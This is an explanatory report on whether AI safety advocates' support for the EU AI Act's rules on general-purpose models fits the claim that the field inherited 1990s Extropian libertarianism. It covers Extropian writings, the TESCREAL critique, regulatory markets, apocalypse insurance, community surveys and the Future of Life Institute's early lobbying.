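# AI safety advocates and the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

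## The question and the European rules in brief

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's main law on AI. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, and regulates sensitive uses, such as software that sorts job applications. It also puts binding duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, and stricter duties on the makers of the most capable ones. Groups that grew out of concern about catastrophic AI risk campaigned for the rules for these models, helped write the code of practice that spells them out, and now press the EU to enforce them in full.

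AI safety advocates' support for the EU rules is puzzling if a common account of their field is right. The field is a loose community of researchers, funders and campaigners who work on the dangers of advanced AI. Some critics, and some people inside the field, say it distrusts the state and trace that distrust to the transhumanists of the 1990s, who hoped to remake human life through technology. Many transhumanists were libertarians who wanted government to leave people and markets alone as far as possible. According to this inheritance claim, the safety field took over their preference for light regulation.

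On its face, the European record looks quite different. In July 2026, weeks before the EU gained the power to fine model companies, the French safety group CeSIA and six other European organisations wrote to the president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, to ask for diligent enforcement. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed, according to that month's issue of CeSIA's newsletter, *Attachez vos ceintures*. In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote to the EU's heads of government. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they said the Commission should be ready to use all its powers, from evaluating models to taking them off the market and fining their makers. Some people from these circles now hold official posts, including Nicolas Moës, who has led The Future Society and is vice-chair of the panel of independent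 scientists that advises the Commission on enforcement.

### The vocabulary of the Act

A general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) is a model that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into many products. The legal definition, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. It excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. Because "significant generality" is hard to measure, Commission guidelines from 2025 added a rule of thumb. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language.

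The provider is the company or other body that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This applies whether or not it charges for the model and wherever it is based, so American and Chinese companies that offer models in Europe are providers too.

In the AI Act, a systemic risk is a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard therefore rises as the best models improve. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale into products that others build on the model. In practice, a model comes under the stricter rules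 if its training used more than a set amount of computing power, or if the European Commission designates it based on criteria that include tested capabilities and number of users.

In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission also listed the dangers it has in mind: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Most of these are familiar to people in the safety field, but the concern with fundamental rights comes from a different tradition, and its place in the rules has caused conflict.

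The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. It is not an independent agency. The Act's references to the AI Office legally mean the Commission itself, so the institution that decides whether to fine a large American company also handles trade with the United States. The Office can demand documents, evaluate models and order corrective measures. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Office is small. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports, citing a Commission official, that it had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance.

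Finally there is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, or simply the Code. The Act tells providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* points out, it does not specify how. The Code fills that gap. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the makers of models with systemic risk need the safety and security chapter. Signing is voluntary, and a provider that stays out may show compliance in some other way, though it cannot opt out of the duties themselves. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. Elon Musk's AI company accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has refused. (A separate code, on labelling AI-generated content, has more than 180 signatories and has nothing to do with systemic risk.)

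### From proposal to enforcement

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, each amended the text and then negotiated a common version with the Commission in three-way talks known as trilogues. They reached a political deal in early December 2023, after a final stretch of talks that lasted 36 hours, according to the online magazine Meer. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has applied in phases since. The first bans took effect in February 2025. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties on model providers began on 2 August.

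Those duties carried no penalties for their first year. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that models released from 2 August 2025 had to comply at once, models already on the market have until 2 August 2027, and the Commission could enforce the rules only from 2 August 2026. On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those with systemic-risk models. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes supervision before that date as very cooperative.

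A 2026 amending law, the AI omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 and, for AI inside regulated products such as machinery, to 2 August 2028, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) notes. The omnibus did not change the dates for the rules on general-purpose models.

### Who counts as a safety advocate

Safety advocates are people and groups mainly concerned with catastrophic or large-scale risk from advanced AI. The clearest case is the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit with a European policy team. It describes its purpose in *About us* as reducing "large-scale, extreme risks" from transformative technologies. The Future Society is a policy non-profit that works on AI governance. SaferAI, based in France, studies how AI companies manage risk, and ControlAI, based in London, campaigns for binding limits on the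 development of superintelligent AI. CeSIA and the Swiss group Pour Demain are also safety advocates, as are individual researchers such as Bengio and Russell when they campaign on these risks. Many people in the wider community came to it through effective altruism, a movement that began around Oxford and applies philosophical reasoning to philanthropy, according to an article in Tech Policy Press.

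Rights groups also defend the Act, often more loudly, but their main concerns are discrimination, privacy, children's safety and similar present harms. Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty International, ARTICLE 19 and the consumer federation BEUC all signed Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, about the forum through which outside groups advise on the Act. When companies lobbied for a pause in 2025, EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) opposed it on grounds of fundamental rights and consumer protection.

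The difference in priorities can affect what the rules require. In March 2025, lawmakers who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, to protest that the draft Code had made it voluntary for providers to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy (*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, 2025). A Code could therefore be strict on catastrophic risk and lax on rights, and someone could support one kind of strictness without caring about the other. Another reason to count the two camps separately is that Amnesty International's enthusiasm for regulation is not evidence of whether the safety field inherited its politics from 1990s transhumanists, since nobody claims that Amnesty did.

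AI companies are a separate group because the rules bind them. Business opinion was divided. Most of the leading model makers signed the Code in 2025, but in July of that year nearly 50 chief executives of major European companies asked the Commission to pause parts of the Act for two years, including the rules for general-purpose models, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Safety advocates are less clearly separate from companies than from rights groups. While the Act was still a proposal, FLI wrote that it worked closely with leading AI developers to prepare its policy positions.

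### Five explanations

At least five explanations are consistent with safety advocates' support for the model rules. They differ over which rules the advocates wanted, in which country, and where the advocates came from. In this report, a prescriptive rule tells a company what to do rather than setting a goal or a price and leaving the means open. A market-friendly instrument works more through prices, liability, insurance, private auditors or disclosure than through official commands.

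If the inheritance claim is right, AI safety advocates inherited a dislike of state direction. They would still have had to deal with the Act, because the Commission proposed a binding regulation in 2021, but they should have favored the lightest option at each stage, such as disclosure over official approval or a company's own tests over a regulator's. Support for the Act alone is therefore weak evidence against the claim, while requests for more than lawmakers were offering are much stronger evidence. CeSIA made a complaint of this kind in July 2026, when it observed that nobody can sell a pressure cooker or a bag of cement in Europe without third-party certification, while AI developers assess themselves against risk thresholds they choose. But CeSIA is one French group speaking five years after the proposal, so its complaint does not show what the field as a whole wanted in 2021 or 2023.

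Advocates may instead adapt to where they work. Asking for binding regulation is normal in Brussels, but a campaigner who starts with that request in Washington may not get a second meeting. If adaptation is the main explanation, the same people and organisations should ask for heavier rules in Europe than in the United States, on the same subject and at about the same time. Such a gap would not show what advocates actually believe, because a libertarian who goes along with European habits would produce the same pattern as a believer in strict regulation who asks for less in front of an American audience. Only private or unguarded statements could tell them apart.

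Another possibility is that some advocates see catastrophic AI risk as an exception. Someone can think that governments regulate most things badly and still want them to regulate a technology that might kill millions of people, much as many opponents of big government accept state control of nuclear material. Such advocates should support the rules on systemic risk but have little enthusiasm for the rest of the Act, including its rules on exam scoring, credit scoring and recruitment, which the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists as high-risk uses. Silence about those rules would prove little, since a group that works on catastrophe has no particular reason to comment on credit scores. Open hostility, or a willingness to trade those rules away, would be stronger evidence of this view. CeSIA, however, has defended the high-risk rules. In *À qui profite la simplification des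 règles ?* it criticised their delay as a loss of protection for citizens. It also called the delay a dangerous precedent that would invite further requests to loosen the law, though a group that cared only about the model rules would also have had that reason to object.

The European advocates may also be different people, who never had a libertarian background to overcome. If so, their careers and early writings should show it, and they should ask for much the same rules wherever they speak. The two staff members on FLI's page about its European work make a small, mixed sample. Mark Brakel was a Dutch diplomat before joining. Risto Uuk had done research for the European Commission on trustworthy AI, but had also supported European policy work at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a Californian organisation close to the centre of the safety field. Someone with a European passport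 and a degree from the London School of Economics may still have ideas from the Bay Area.

The last explanation is that the Code mostly turned companies' existing safety frameworks into law. Several leading companies had already published these documents, in which a company sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. If this explanation is right, even advocates with libertarian leanings could easily support the Code, because the state would only be holding companies to their own promises. The Code's text should also match the frameworks closely, companies should sign with little resistance, and advocates should be less enthusiastic where the rules go beyond existing practice.

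How demanding the rules look depends on what they are compared with. Fortune (2026), considering the whole Act, called them among the most aggressive the high-tech sector had faced. CeSIA called the duties on model providers "decidedly minimal" compared with those on makers of large aircraft, who must show the EU's aviation regulator that any single failure that could bring down the plane has a probability below one in a billion per flight hour.

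Several of these explanations can be true at once. An American organisation might send European staff to Brussels, let them ask for what is politically acceptable there, and find that the result resembles what the companies already do. Adaptation, different people and familiar content would then all apply. The exception explanation even depends on part of the inheritance claim, because it assumes a general dislike of regulation from which AI is exempt. Other combinations are harder to sustain. A group that keeps asking for heavier rules than lawmakers offer, in both Washington and Brussels, might be making an exception for catastrophe or might never have shared the libertarian outlook. Neither a preference for the lightest instrument nor a habit of fitting in with local politics would explain its conduct.

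## The case for a libertarian inheritance, from the 1990s to today

The case for a libertarian inheritance is strongest when it does not depend on how safety advocates vote today. The field's founders either were libertarians or learned to think about technology among libertarians, and habits of thought can outlast political affiliation. A researcher who joined in 2020 and votes centre-left may still first propose liability, insurance or private auditors for a dangerous AI model, because the founders took those remedies seriously and expected little of regulators. The claim therefore rests mainly on what the founders wrote and what their successors propose, and surveys of advocates' politics can weaken it but not settle it.

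### What the Extropians wrote about markets and government

The Extropians were the first organised movement of modern transhumanists. The philosopher Max More was president of their Extropy Institute and edited its journal, *Extropy*. More (1996) recalled in a message to members that their email list began in August 1991. Much of the movement's arguing took place there.

More revised the movement's creed several times. Version 2.6, *The Extropian Principles* (1996), listed boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Most of the politics came under spontaneous order, a pattern that forms without a designer because many separate elements follow the same rules. *Order Without Orderers*, an Extropian essay that a website reprinted in 2023, starts its list of examples with economic markets.

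More argued that an economy is too complicated for any group of experts to understand, whereas market prices carry more information than any person or organisation could gather. He also argued that central command narrows the range of things people try, so a society that relies on it discovers less and tolerates less dissent. Extropians therefore had "no use for the technocratic idea of central control by self-proclaimed experts". More accepted that imposed orders have their place, and he thought that a pure free market did not yet exist. Someone who applied this reasoning to AI would doubt that the AI Office could judge which models are safe.

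He came closest to the subject of safety regulation in a passage on self-experimentation. Extropians, he wrote, resist people who use the "institutionalized coercion of the State" to impose their own judgements about which methods are safe and effective. He had in mind brain-enhancing chemicals, neural implants and other ways people might alter themselves, where the person who takes the risk also bears most of it. An AI model that helps somebody make a pathogen endangers people who never agreed to the risk. A strict Extropian could therefore reject drug regulation and still want action on the AI model. This makes the passage weaker support for the inheritance claim than it first appears.

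Other parts of the document go well beyond support for markets. According to More, humanity was leaving behind democracy, along with tribalism, feudalism and authoritarianism, on its way to a "polycentric system of distributed power". His ten core books included Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* and *The Machinery of Freedom*, in which the economist David Friedman argues that private firms could do the work of the state. More added that listing a book did not imply full agreement with it. A portrait in the Ottawa Citizen (1995) described a mix of Rand, Friedrich Hayek (the economist most closely associated with spontaneous order), Nietzsche, comic books and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them).

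Some members wanted the market to supply law itself. *Privately Produced Law*, which Bell (1991) wrote for *Extropy* as a law student on its editorial committee, started from the fall of communism in Central and Eastern Europe. Bell wrote that almost everyone there agreed on privatising farms and steel mills, and some would add railways, so the pressing question was where to stop. In a post to the Extropians' list, Finney (1997) described a market in which people choose which set of laws to live under and the market sets the price of each set. Finney warned that the outcome might not be libertarian, because where most people despise some liberty, living under laws that protect it could be prohibitively expensive.

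Other members did not accept the idea. *RE: POL: Extropianism and Politics*, a 1999 post, argued that markets had no record of managing the use of force. Russia at the time suggested that they would manage it badly, since unpoliced people often gain by acting like criminals. The scheme would also need ever more contracts, first between customers and protection agencies and then between the agencies. Sandberg (2002), answering a newcomer's question about private protection agencies, wrote that members had debated the subject "a lot and fiercely".

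Spontaneous order had its doubters too. Robin Hanson, though an economist sympathetic to markets, admitted in a message to the list that he had trouble seeing why it was so central (Hanson, 1996). The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in a reply by More (1996), objected that a complex economy might settle into any of many arrangements, with no guarantee that it would find the best one.

In August 1996 More decided to drop spontaneous order from the creed. More (1996) told the list that it confused people and seemed to commit Extropians to liking every order that arose spontaneously. He planned to replace it with "Self-Ownership", if anything a more libertarian idea, but the heading in version 3.0, which More (1998) called *A Transhumanist Declaration*, was "Open Society". Extropians now favoured the rule of law and did not treat any particular economic structure as an ultimate end. More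 had credited "the market price system" with encouraging conservation and innovation in 1996, but in 1998 he credited "an effective economic system". He remained "skeptical of coercive political solutions" and still rejected control by experts, though he now specified coercive control. A newcomer who read only the 1998 text would have found something closer to ordinary liberalism, with a strong suspicion of officials, than the fairly radical libertarianism absorbed by someone who joined in 1991.

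### From the mailing list to the safety field

Several people on the list later shaped thinking about AI risk. *A double feature on the Extropians*, an essay about the list's archive, names Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom, Hanson and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler as prominent members. Its author was surprised at how much of the present debate about AI and human extinction had already taken place there in 1996. Bostrom later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Anders Sandberg, who had answered the question about private police, also worked. The institute shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism, the effective altruism movement's main organisation, as the philosopher Émile P. Torres recounted at an event transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*.

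Yudkowsky is the clearest case. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which has studied the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, and founded LessWrong, the website around which the rationalist community formed, according to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*. Rationalists try to reason better and, under Yudkowsky's influence, talk a great deal about AI. In June 1999, when he was nineteen, his signature on emails to the Extropians list included "Voting for Libertarians" and "Heading for Singularity", as in a message about the list's lost archives (Yudkowsky, 1999). The singularity is the point at which technological change, usually through superhuman AI, becomes too fast to foresee.

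The personal and institutional links are real, but being on a mailing list is weak evidence of belief, as Hanson's and Goertzel's messages show. Members of the safety field have also moved a long way from the Extropians on the question that matters most to the field, whether to rush toward advanced AI. In 1996 More condemned "apocalyptic environmentalism" for its doomsday predictions and urged Extropians to surge ahead. An announcement on the Extropians' list in 1999 invited people to join a new group that wanted to bring about the singularity as fast as possible. Safety advocates now make doomsday predictions themselves and want AI companies to slow down. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* describes a meeting on AI futures between More, Sandberg, the transhumanist Natasha Vita-More and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky wanted far stronger guarantees than the other three, who stressed the danger of *not*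 building advanced AI and defended several layers of imperfect safeguards.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky recalls learning as a child that all government rests on violence, and he still counts himself among old-school "liberaltarians". Yet he wants an international treaty that would gather the expensive chips used for large AI models into a limited number of supervised data centres, with conventional airstrikes as the last resort against a country that defied it. He bases this position on how far the harm could spread. If a product endangers only customers who understand the risk, he leaves the matter to them and the company. If it can hurt bystanders, he thinks a city or country should decide. If it can kill people on the other side of the planet, he thinks governments must negotiate. He admits that some politicians are more sensible than "angry libertarian literature"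 had led him to expect.

Yudkowsky has the clearest libertarian record of the founders, yet he asks for one of the most coercive policies anyone has proposed. This is hard to reconcile with the simple version of the inheritance claim. It fits much better with the idea that some advocates treat catastrophic AI risk as an exception to their libertarian views. His rule would leave much of ordinary consumer protection to buyers and sellers, and there is no sign in it that he has come to favor regulation in general. But he is an American writing about a treaty, so his case is weak evidence about campaigners in Paris or Brussels.

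### Gebru and Torres on shared roots

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have written the best-known account of these connections. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. Their 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, which Gebru's institute, DAIR, introduces in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, is about why so many organisations want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broader abilities than any so far. Torres told the Truthdig audience that the acronym began as a convenience, because it had become unmanageable to list all the movements that one person, such as Bostrom, belonged to.

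Most of their argument concerns eugenics. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they trace the values behind the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenic tradition. Torres gave the history in more detail at the Truthdig event. Early twentieth-century eugenicists wanted to improve the population by influencing who had children, and some of them imagined a species superior to humanity, which was the beginning of transhumanism. After genetic engineering arrived in the 1970s, a new generation of eugenicists looked to technology instead of controlled breeding. Modern transhumanists took up that method in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and its defenders call it "liberal" eugenics because it is supposed to leave the choice to individuals.

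Gebru and Torres also object to the movements' utopianism, the hope of a future in which people become digital, live indefinitely and colonise space. They add that engineers can test a system built for a particular purpose but can't properly test an undefined system that is supposed to do everything, so nobody can deliver on promises of "safe AGI".

Libertarianism has a much smaller part. In Tribune's interview *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), Torres called Extropianism "very libertarian" and noted that *Atlas Shrugged* was on its reading list. That describes one of the seven movements in the 1990s, not how effective altruists think about a regulator's powers today. At the Truthdig event, Gebru said all the movements share the utilitarian habit of maximising some measure of value, and Torres agreed. A utilitarian who calculates that a ban would save the most lives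 has no principled objection to the ban. Gebru and Torres could therefore be right about eugenics and utopia even if the claim of a libertarian inheritance is wrong, and the reverse is also possible. Their best support for that claim is the evidence that the same people turn up in one movement after another.

The writer Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, doubts that the label is informative. Brennan argues that the beliefs are only loosely connected and that much of what offends Torres is ordinary moral philosophy. Torres objects, for instance, to Yudkowsky's argument that torturing one person is preferable to putting specks of dust in the eyes of an unimaginably large number of people. Philosophers with no connection to Silicon Valley have been inventing repugnant cases like that for generations. In the version on the Effective Altruism Forum, Brennan defines Extropianism in terms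 of settling space and creating posthuman minds and does not mention markets.

The bundle also groups people who want opposite things. Accelerationists think AI should advance as quickly as possible, and "doomers" such as Yudkowsky think it will probably kill everyone. Torres accepts this division but treats it as a disagreement about probability between people who share a vision of the future. Globaïa, which has published a guide to the paper, notes that the argument concerns the ideologies behind the race to AGI and that not everyone associated with them holds all of the views. The division may well be a detail in a history of utopian thought, but it matters a great deal for predicting who will support the AI Office, because one camp wants the Office to have more power and the other would be happy to see it closed.

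### Regulatory markets

If founders' attitudes survive anywhere, they should survive in the policies that people in and around the field have designed. One of the most developed is regulatory markets, which Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019. Clark worked on policy at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, and Hadfield is a scholar of law and economics.

The government first sets a target, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents for a type of AI system. It then licenses private companies as regulators if they can show that their methods can meet the target. By law, every AI developer must buy the services of one of these regulators, follow its rules and submit to its inspections. Because the regulators compete for customers, each has a reason to find cheaper and less burdensome ways of meeting the target. The government monitors the outcomes and can withdraw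 the licence of a regulator whose clients fall short.

The reasoning is close to More's argument about knowledge. Officials cannot keep up with a fast-moving technology, whereas competing companies can hire specialists and try different methods. But Clark and Hadfield give the state a much larger role than More would have liked. The state sets the goals, forces developers to take part and can put a private regulator out of business.

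The scheme has two main problems. Developers choose their own regulator, so they have an incentive to look for a lenient one, much as banks before 2008 paid credit-rating agencies to assess the securities they were selling. A vigilant government could counter this by checking each regulator's results. The second problem is harder to fix, because the scheme depends on those results being measurable. Car accidents are common enough for a government to compare one regulator's record with another's. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there are no records to compare, and the government might learn which regulator was bad only after the harm was done.

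Support for private inspectors is also poor evidence of libertarian ancestry, because European product law has long relied on them. When CeSIA complained that a pressure cooker needs third-party certification and an AI model does not, it was referring to certification by bodies that national authorities appoint, many of them private companies. These bodies check products against requirements set by public law, whereas Clark and Hadfield's regulators would write the detailed rules themselves. Even so, someone could support private auditing of AI companies because of either Hayek or European product law.

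Insurers can play a similar part without a licence to regulate. According to the Institute for Law & AI, which studies the legal side of AI risk, an insurer that helps its customers reduce risk can charge lower premiums and win business. Once it has sold a policy, it also pays out less if its customers have fewer accidents. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and use devices that record how people drive.

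### Apocalypse insurance

In November 2023, Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, applied the idea of insurance to human extinction in a post titled *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* (So8res, 2023). He set out to show that a libertarian can consistently want to restrain AI companies, which is some evidence that he expected readers to worry that the two conflict.

Soares starts with a neighbour whose factory covers your garden in lead dust. Many libertarians would say that the neighbour should pay for the damage, so that the price of running the factory includes the harm to other people, which economists call internalising an externality. But if the damage is greater than the person responsible could ever pay, the victims bear the rest. Insurance can prevent this. Suppose that each of a hundred people has a 1% chance of causing damage worth ten times everything they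 own. On average one of them will do so, and the group can cover the bill if each member pays in a tenth of their wealth. Soares argues that letting people take such risks without cover amounts to allowing theft, because they keep any gains while others pay for the damage.

Ordinary insurance doesn't work for extinction because nobody would be left to make a claim, so an insurer could sell the policy for almost nothing. Soares would instead make developers pay in advance, buying consent from everyone whose lives they put at risk. He compares this to charging airlines a tiny sum for the chance that a plane falls on your house. The premium would be roughly the probability of destroying the world multiplied by the value of what would be lost, and developers could borrow against the wealth they expect to create. A company that lowered the probability by taking more care would pay less.

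A commenter in the discussion of *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI* tried to estimate the payments, using forecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100 and valuing the world at twenty years of economic output. If output is about $110 trillion a year, the total is around $8.4 trillion, or roughly $1,000 for each person alive. At the 10% risk that many people in the safety field consider plausible, the total would be more than twenty-five times as much. The amount therefore depends almost entirely on whose probability estimate is used, and commenters objected that having a central authority set the payments is a poor way to discover a price. Soares acknowledged this problem and left open how to count people who have not been born.

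Another objection is to the libertarian principle itself. AI systems might never attack anyone but still work better and more cheaply than people, take all the jobs and outbid everyone for land and energy. On a strict libertarian view, people who lose in fair competition have no claim on the winners, even if they lose everything. Apocalypse insurance applies to an AI company that endangers your life, but much less clearly to one that leaves you unable to earn a living.

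Soares did not expect any government to adopt the scheme. He instead advocated a worldwide, state-enforced halt to AI development. He said he had spent years on technical research partly because he did not expect government intervention to work, and that he turned to it as a last resort because "governments are the tools we have". He would have preferred a system without coercion, in which companies either paid or lost the right to trade with everyone else.

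This AI safety advocate distrusts government and prefers markets, as the inheritance claim says, yet he asks for one of the heaviest interventions imaginable. The claim is therefore better at describing what some advocates would like in an ideal world than at predicting what they will ask lawmakers to do.

### What surveys show about the community's politics

Soares and Yudkowsky are unusually prominent, and most people in the wider community describe their politics quite differently. In 2024, 2,078 people took part in the effective altruism movement's survey of its members. Asked about their political views, 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 11.9% in the centre and 4.5% on the right, while 7.3% chose "libertarian", a separate option. The left and centre-left together made up 76.6% in the 2022 survey. The libertarian share was higher in the earliest surveys, which began in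 2014, and has been fairly steady in recent years.

Conversion to libertarianism explains little of the fall in the left-wing share since 2022. Among respondents the organisers could track between surveys, 228 had called themselves left-wing in 2022. Two years later, 61 of them had moved to the centre-left and one had become a libertarian. Three of the 292 who had been on the centre-left had also become libertarians.

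Americans in general are much less left-wing. In YouGov's *Political Ideology* (2024), a July poll of 1,136 US adult citizens, 12% called themselves very liberal, 15% liberal and 33% moderate. The comparison is rough, because the questions differ and the effective altruists live in many countries. The effective altruists are also young, with a median age of 31, and nearly 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25. A group like that would probably lean left whatever the origins of its ideas.

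The libertarian strand is easier to see among rationalists. In a survey of readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with rationalists, nearly 70% placed themselves on the left half of the political scale. The most common political label they chose was "liberal", followed by "social democratic" and then "libertarian". Readers who identified with LessWrong leaned slightly further left than the rest. The founder of LessWrong voted for libertarians in 1999. Most of the site's readers today do not call themselves libertarian, though the label is still among their three most popular.

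Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, are closer to the centre of the safety field than the average effective altruist. In April 2024 the software company AE Studio surveyed both groups separately, with about 375 respondents in total (Berg 2024, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*). The effective altruists were lukewarm about longtermism, judging by their answers to two statements about the movement's shift towards it, which the organisers cited in the discussion that followed. Someone who joined the movement to fight malaria counts as much in a survey of effective altruists as someone who drafts AI policy, so the 70% figure is a poor estimate for safety advocates in particular.

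People chose whether to answer all of these community surveys. The organisers of the effective altruists' survey say that nobody knows the movement's true composition, and they suspect that less committed members are less likely to respond. If libertarians tend to read LessWrong without joining anything, or dislike filling in forms about their identity, the surveys will understate their share, and a larger sample would not correct that. Surveys also count every respondent equally. If the founders' ideas spread through their books, their grants and the people they hired, a few libertarians could have had influence on the field far out of proportion to their 7.3% share.

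For Europe, the most relevant result is the breakdown by country. In each of the countries with the most effective altruists, at least about 35% of them described themselves as "left" rather than centre-left, so the pattern is not peculiar to the United States. One member of the movement objected that most of what these effective altruists call "left" would count as centre-left, or even moderately right-wing, in France or Sweden. That is plausible, and the survey cannot rule it out, because it asked people where they stood between left and right, not what they thought of regulation. A Swedish social democrat and a Californian who wants a carbon tax but distrusts planning agencies could both tick "centre-left" and yet might want very different things from the AI Office.

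## Bringing general-purpose models into the AI Act, 2021 to 2023

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI systems according to their intended purpose, as stated by the company that built them. Software for ranking job applicants was high-risk, so its maker had to document how it worked and show that it was accurate before selling it. The maker of a spam filter had almost no duties. The Commission estimated that no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the negotiations.

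Large language models fitted this scheme badly. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could write advertisements, summarise contracts or rank job applicants, and OpenAI had not designed it for any of these tasks in particular. A model with no particular purpose could escape the high-risk rules. If a small company turned such a model into a recruitment tool, that company would have to meet all the requirements, though it had not chosen the training data and usually could not inspect it. The proposal said only that suppliers of pre-trained models should cooperate, "as appropriate", with the companies that used them. The Commission had assumed that these companies would get the information they needed from their suppliers, which was more realistic when most models did one job, such as sorting images.

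The gap was widest for the dangers that worry safety advocates. Rules on high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants or scoring exams, would not apply when a person asks a chatbot how to make a pathogen more infectious. The company best placed to prevent that harm is the one that trained the model.

### What the Future of Life Institute asked for

FLI's European team started work in Brussels in 2021, shortly after the Commission published its proposal. Brakel and Uuk (2022), in *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread for effective altruists, said their priorities in Europe were to reduce the risk, including existential risk, from increasingly powerful AI and to regulate autonomous weapons. They had chosen the AI Act because it was the first AI legislation from a major regulator and could influence how other governments later dealt with more powerful systems. Uuk added that many Europeans would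 be better placed to work on EU policy than to "try to become Americans".

This thread is some of the best evidence of what the two men thought privately. If they had disliked regulation and gone along with it only to be heard in Brussels, they could have admitted that to effective altruists, but they expressed no such reluctance. However, the thread was public and also advertised a job on their team, so they were unlikely to admit it there.

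The Future of Life Institute (FLI) set out its demands in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*, published in May 2022. The paper first defined a general-purpose system as one that performs generally applicable functions, such as translation or image recognition, and can have several intended and unintended purposes. A system that only spots skin cancer has one purpose, but one that also spots potholes in photographs of roads is already on the way to being general-purpose. FLI made the definition very broad on purpose. Software can move into new fields faster than the EU can pass laws, so FLI wanted the Act to cover such systems by default.

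Their providers would then have to meet the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and its other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible". They would have to assess foreseeable misuse, give customers safety information, keep looking for new risks after release and register their systems in an EU database. Only the duty to assess misuse could cover the use of a model to make a pathogen or carry out a cyberattack, since no provider intends its model for either.

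The most demanding proposal was FLI's call for a third-party conformity assessment. Before a provider could sell a general-purpose system, such as a language model, an appointed outside certifier called a notified body would examine its quality management and technical documentation. The provider could then attach the CE mark found on toys and electrical goods. The Commission's proposed Act reserved outside checks of this kind mainly for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and let most makers of high-risk systems, including software that marks exams, assess themselves.

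Finally, FLI wanted the original developer to count as the provider, and companies that substantially adapted a system to take on a provider's duties too. It argued that this would reduce the burden on the hundreds of smaller companies building on each system, a point it credited to ALLAI, an organisation that works on responsible AI.

Nothing in the paper concerns human extinction. FLI mentioned anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, extremist content and leaks of personal data, all of which a rights group could have cited. FLI seems to have adapted its reasons to Brussels, but not its remedy, which was more demanding than the one under discussion and went further than it needed to if it was trying to fit in with local opinion.

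### Influence and Silicon Valley money

In November 2022 Politico profiled FLI as a lobbying group, backed by Elon Musk, that had influenced some of the most controversial parts of the Act. According to NEWS.am's English summary of the profile, Google and Microsoft had lost arguments to FLI. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German conservative MEP Axel Voss, said the team was pragmatic and had legal and technical expertise, but was "sometimes a bit too worried about technology". Others feared that FLI's interest in unlikely threats would distract from more pressing problems.

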